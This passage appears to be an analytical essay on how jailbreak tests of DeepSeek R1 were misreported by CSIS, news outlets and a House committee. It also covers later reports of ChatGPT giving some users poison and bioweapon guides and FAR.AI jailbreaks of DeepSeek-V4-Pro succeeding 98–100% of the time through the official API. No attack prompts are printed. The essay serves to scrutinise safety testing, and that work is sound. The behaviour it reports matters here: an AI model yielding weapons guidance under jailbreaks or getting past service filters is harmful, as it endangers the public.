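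CSIS went further, writing that DeepSeek was "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". Enkrypt AI had measured R1's replies to the firm's own testers. It had no data on criminals, whose choice of model also depends on price, habit and availability. The number is also wrong for computer crime, because Enkrypt AI tested malicious code separately and put R1 at about four times o1's rate. CSIS also cited a finding by the security firm Check Point that criminals were using DeepSeek to write software that steals passwords. This is real evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with other models.

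Cisco's figures were also misreported. CSIS misread GPT-4o's rate as the share of prompts it blocked, and made the same mistake with Google's Gemini, saying it blocked 64% when the correct figure is 36%. TechRadar attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the next model in Cisco's results.

SecurityWeek changed Cisco's result more subtly, writing that all of the jailbreak attempts against R1 had succeeded. Cisco had claimed only that it found a working jailbreak for every request.

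Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 had provided "recipes for chemical concoctions". Cisco's post reports only affirmative answers and doesn't mention recipes. R1 may well have written recipes, since HarmBench includes requests of that kind, but Fortune's wording could easily lead readers to think someone had checked them.

Some readers also combined two tests into one by attaching Cisco's rates of 100% for R1, 96% for Llama and 86% for GPT-4o to Amodei's remark that DeepSeek had done worst on bioweapons. Amodei gave no figures, and Cisco's test covered six kinds of harm and was mostly about subjects other than biological weapons.

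### The House committee's report

A congressional report on DeepSeek left out the weapons findings. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced the report on 16 April 2025. The report's four main findings concern the transfer of users' data to China, censorship, the copying of American models and DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips.

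The House Select Committee on China's report cites Cisco's jailbreak test once, in a note supporting the claim that DeepSeek, by its own admission, sends Americans' data to China. The note also cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, which is relevant, but Cisco's post contains nothing about where the data goes.

In its recommendations, the committee suggests that export rules could define AI models by abilities such as "assisting in the creation of weapons", but it did not connect this idea to any test of R1. Two months later, Clark gave the same committee Anthropic's figures on pathogens and refusals.

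The committee's announcement also misstated the committee's own report. The report states that DeepSeek reportedly altered or suppressed its responses in 85% of cases involving politically sensitive topics. The announcement changed this to more than 85% of "DeepSeek's responses", which reads as if the model censored nearly everything it wrote.

### Later findings about ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Journal's February 2025 article contrasted R1's bioweapon plan with ChatGPT's refusals, but in 2026 the newspaper reported that ChatGPT had been giving some users similar help. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

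OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The Journal also reported that executives had told staff the models should not refuse too often, because frequent refusals would hinder health researchers.

These reports are in one respect more worrying than any test of R1, because they concern real users. They don't give a rate to compare with R1's, since The Decoder doesn't say how many of the requests ChatGPT refused. The employees also remarked on how easy the guides were to follow, but an easy guide can still be wrong. Still, the reports weaken any claim that dangerous answers were peculiar to DeepSeek or to open-weight models.

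DeepSeek's later models got much better at refusing direct requests. When Pelrine and two colleagues at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, it refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but their jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. A test's result would therefore have depended on whether it used direct requests or jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable, so the FAR.AI team also checked for this in V4-Pro. The model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. The answers counted as successes are therefore less likely to be empty, but general ability at chemistry doesn't prove that a particular weapons answer is correct.

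Pelrine and his colleagues made all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API. In its 2025 safety report, DeepSeek had relied on a filter in its own service to stop most jailbreaks of R1. If the company had a similar filter on the V4-Pro API, it did not stop Pelrine's attacks.
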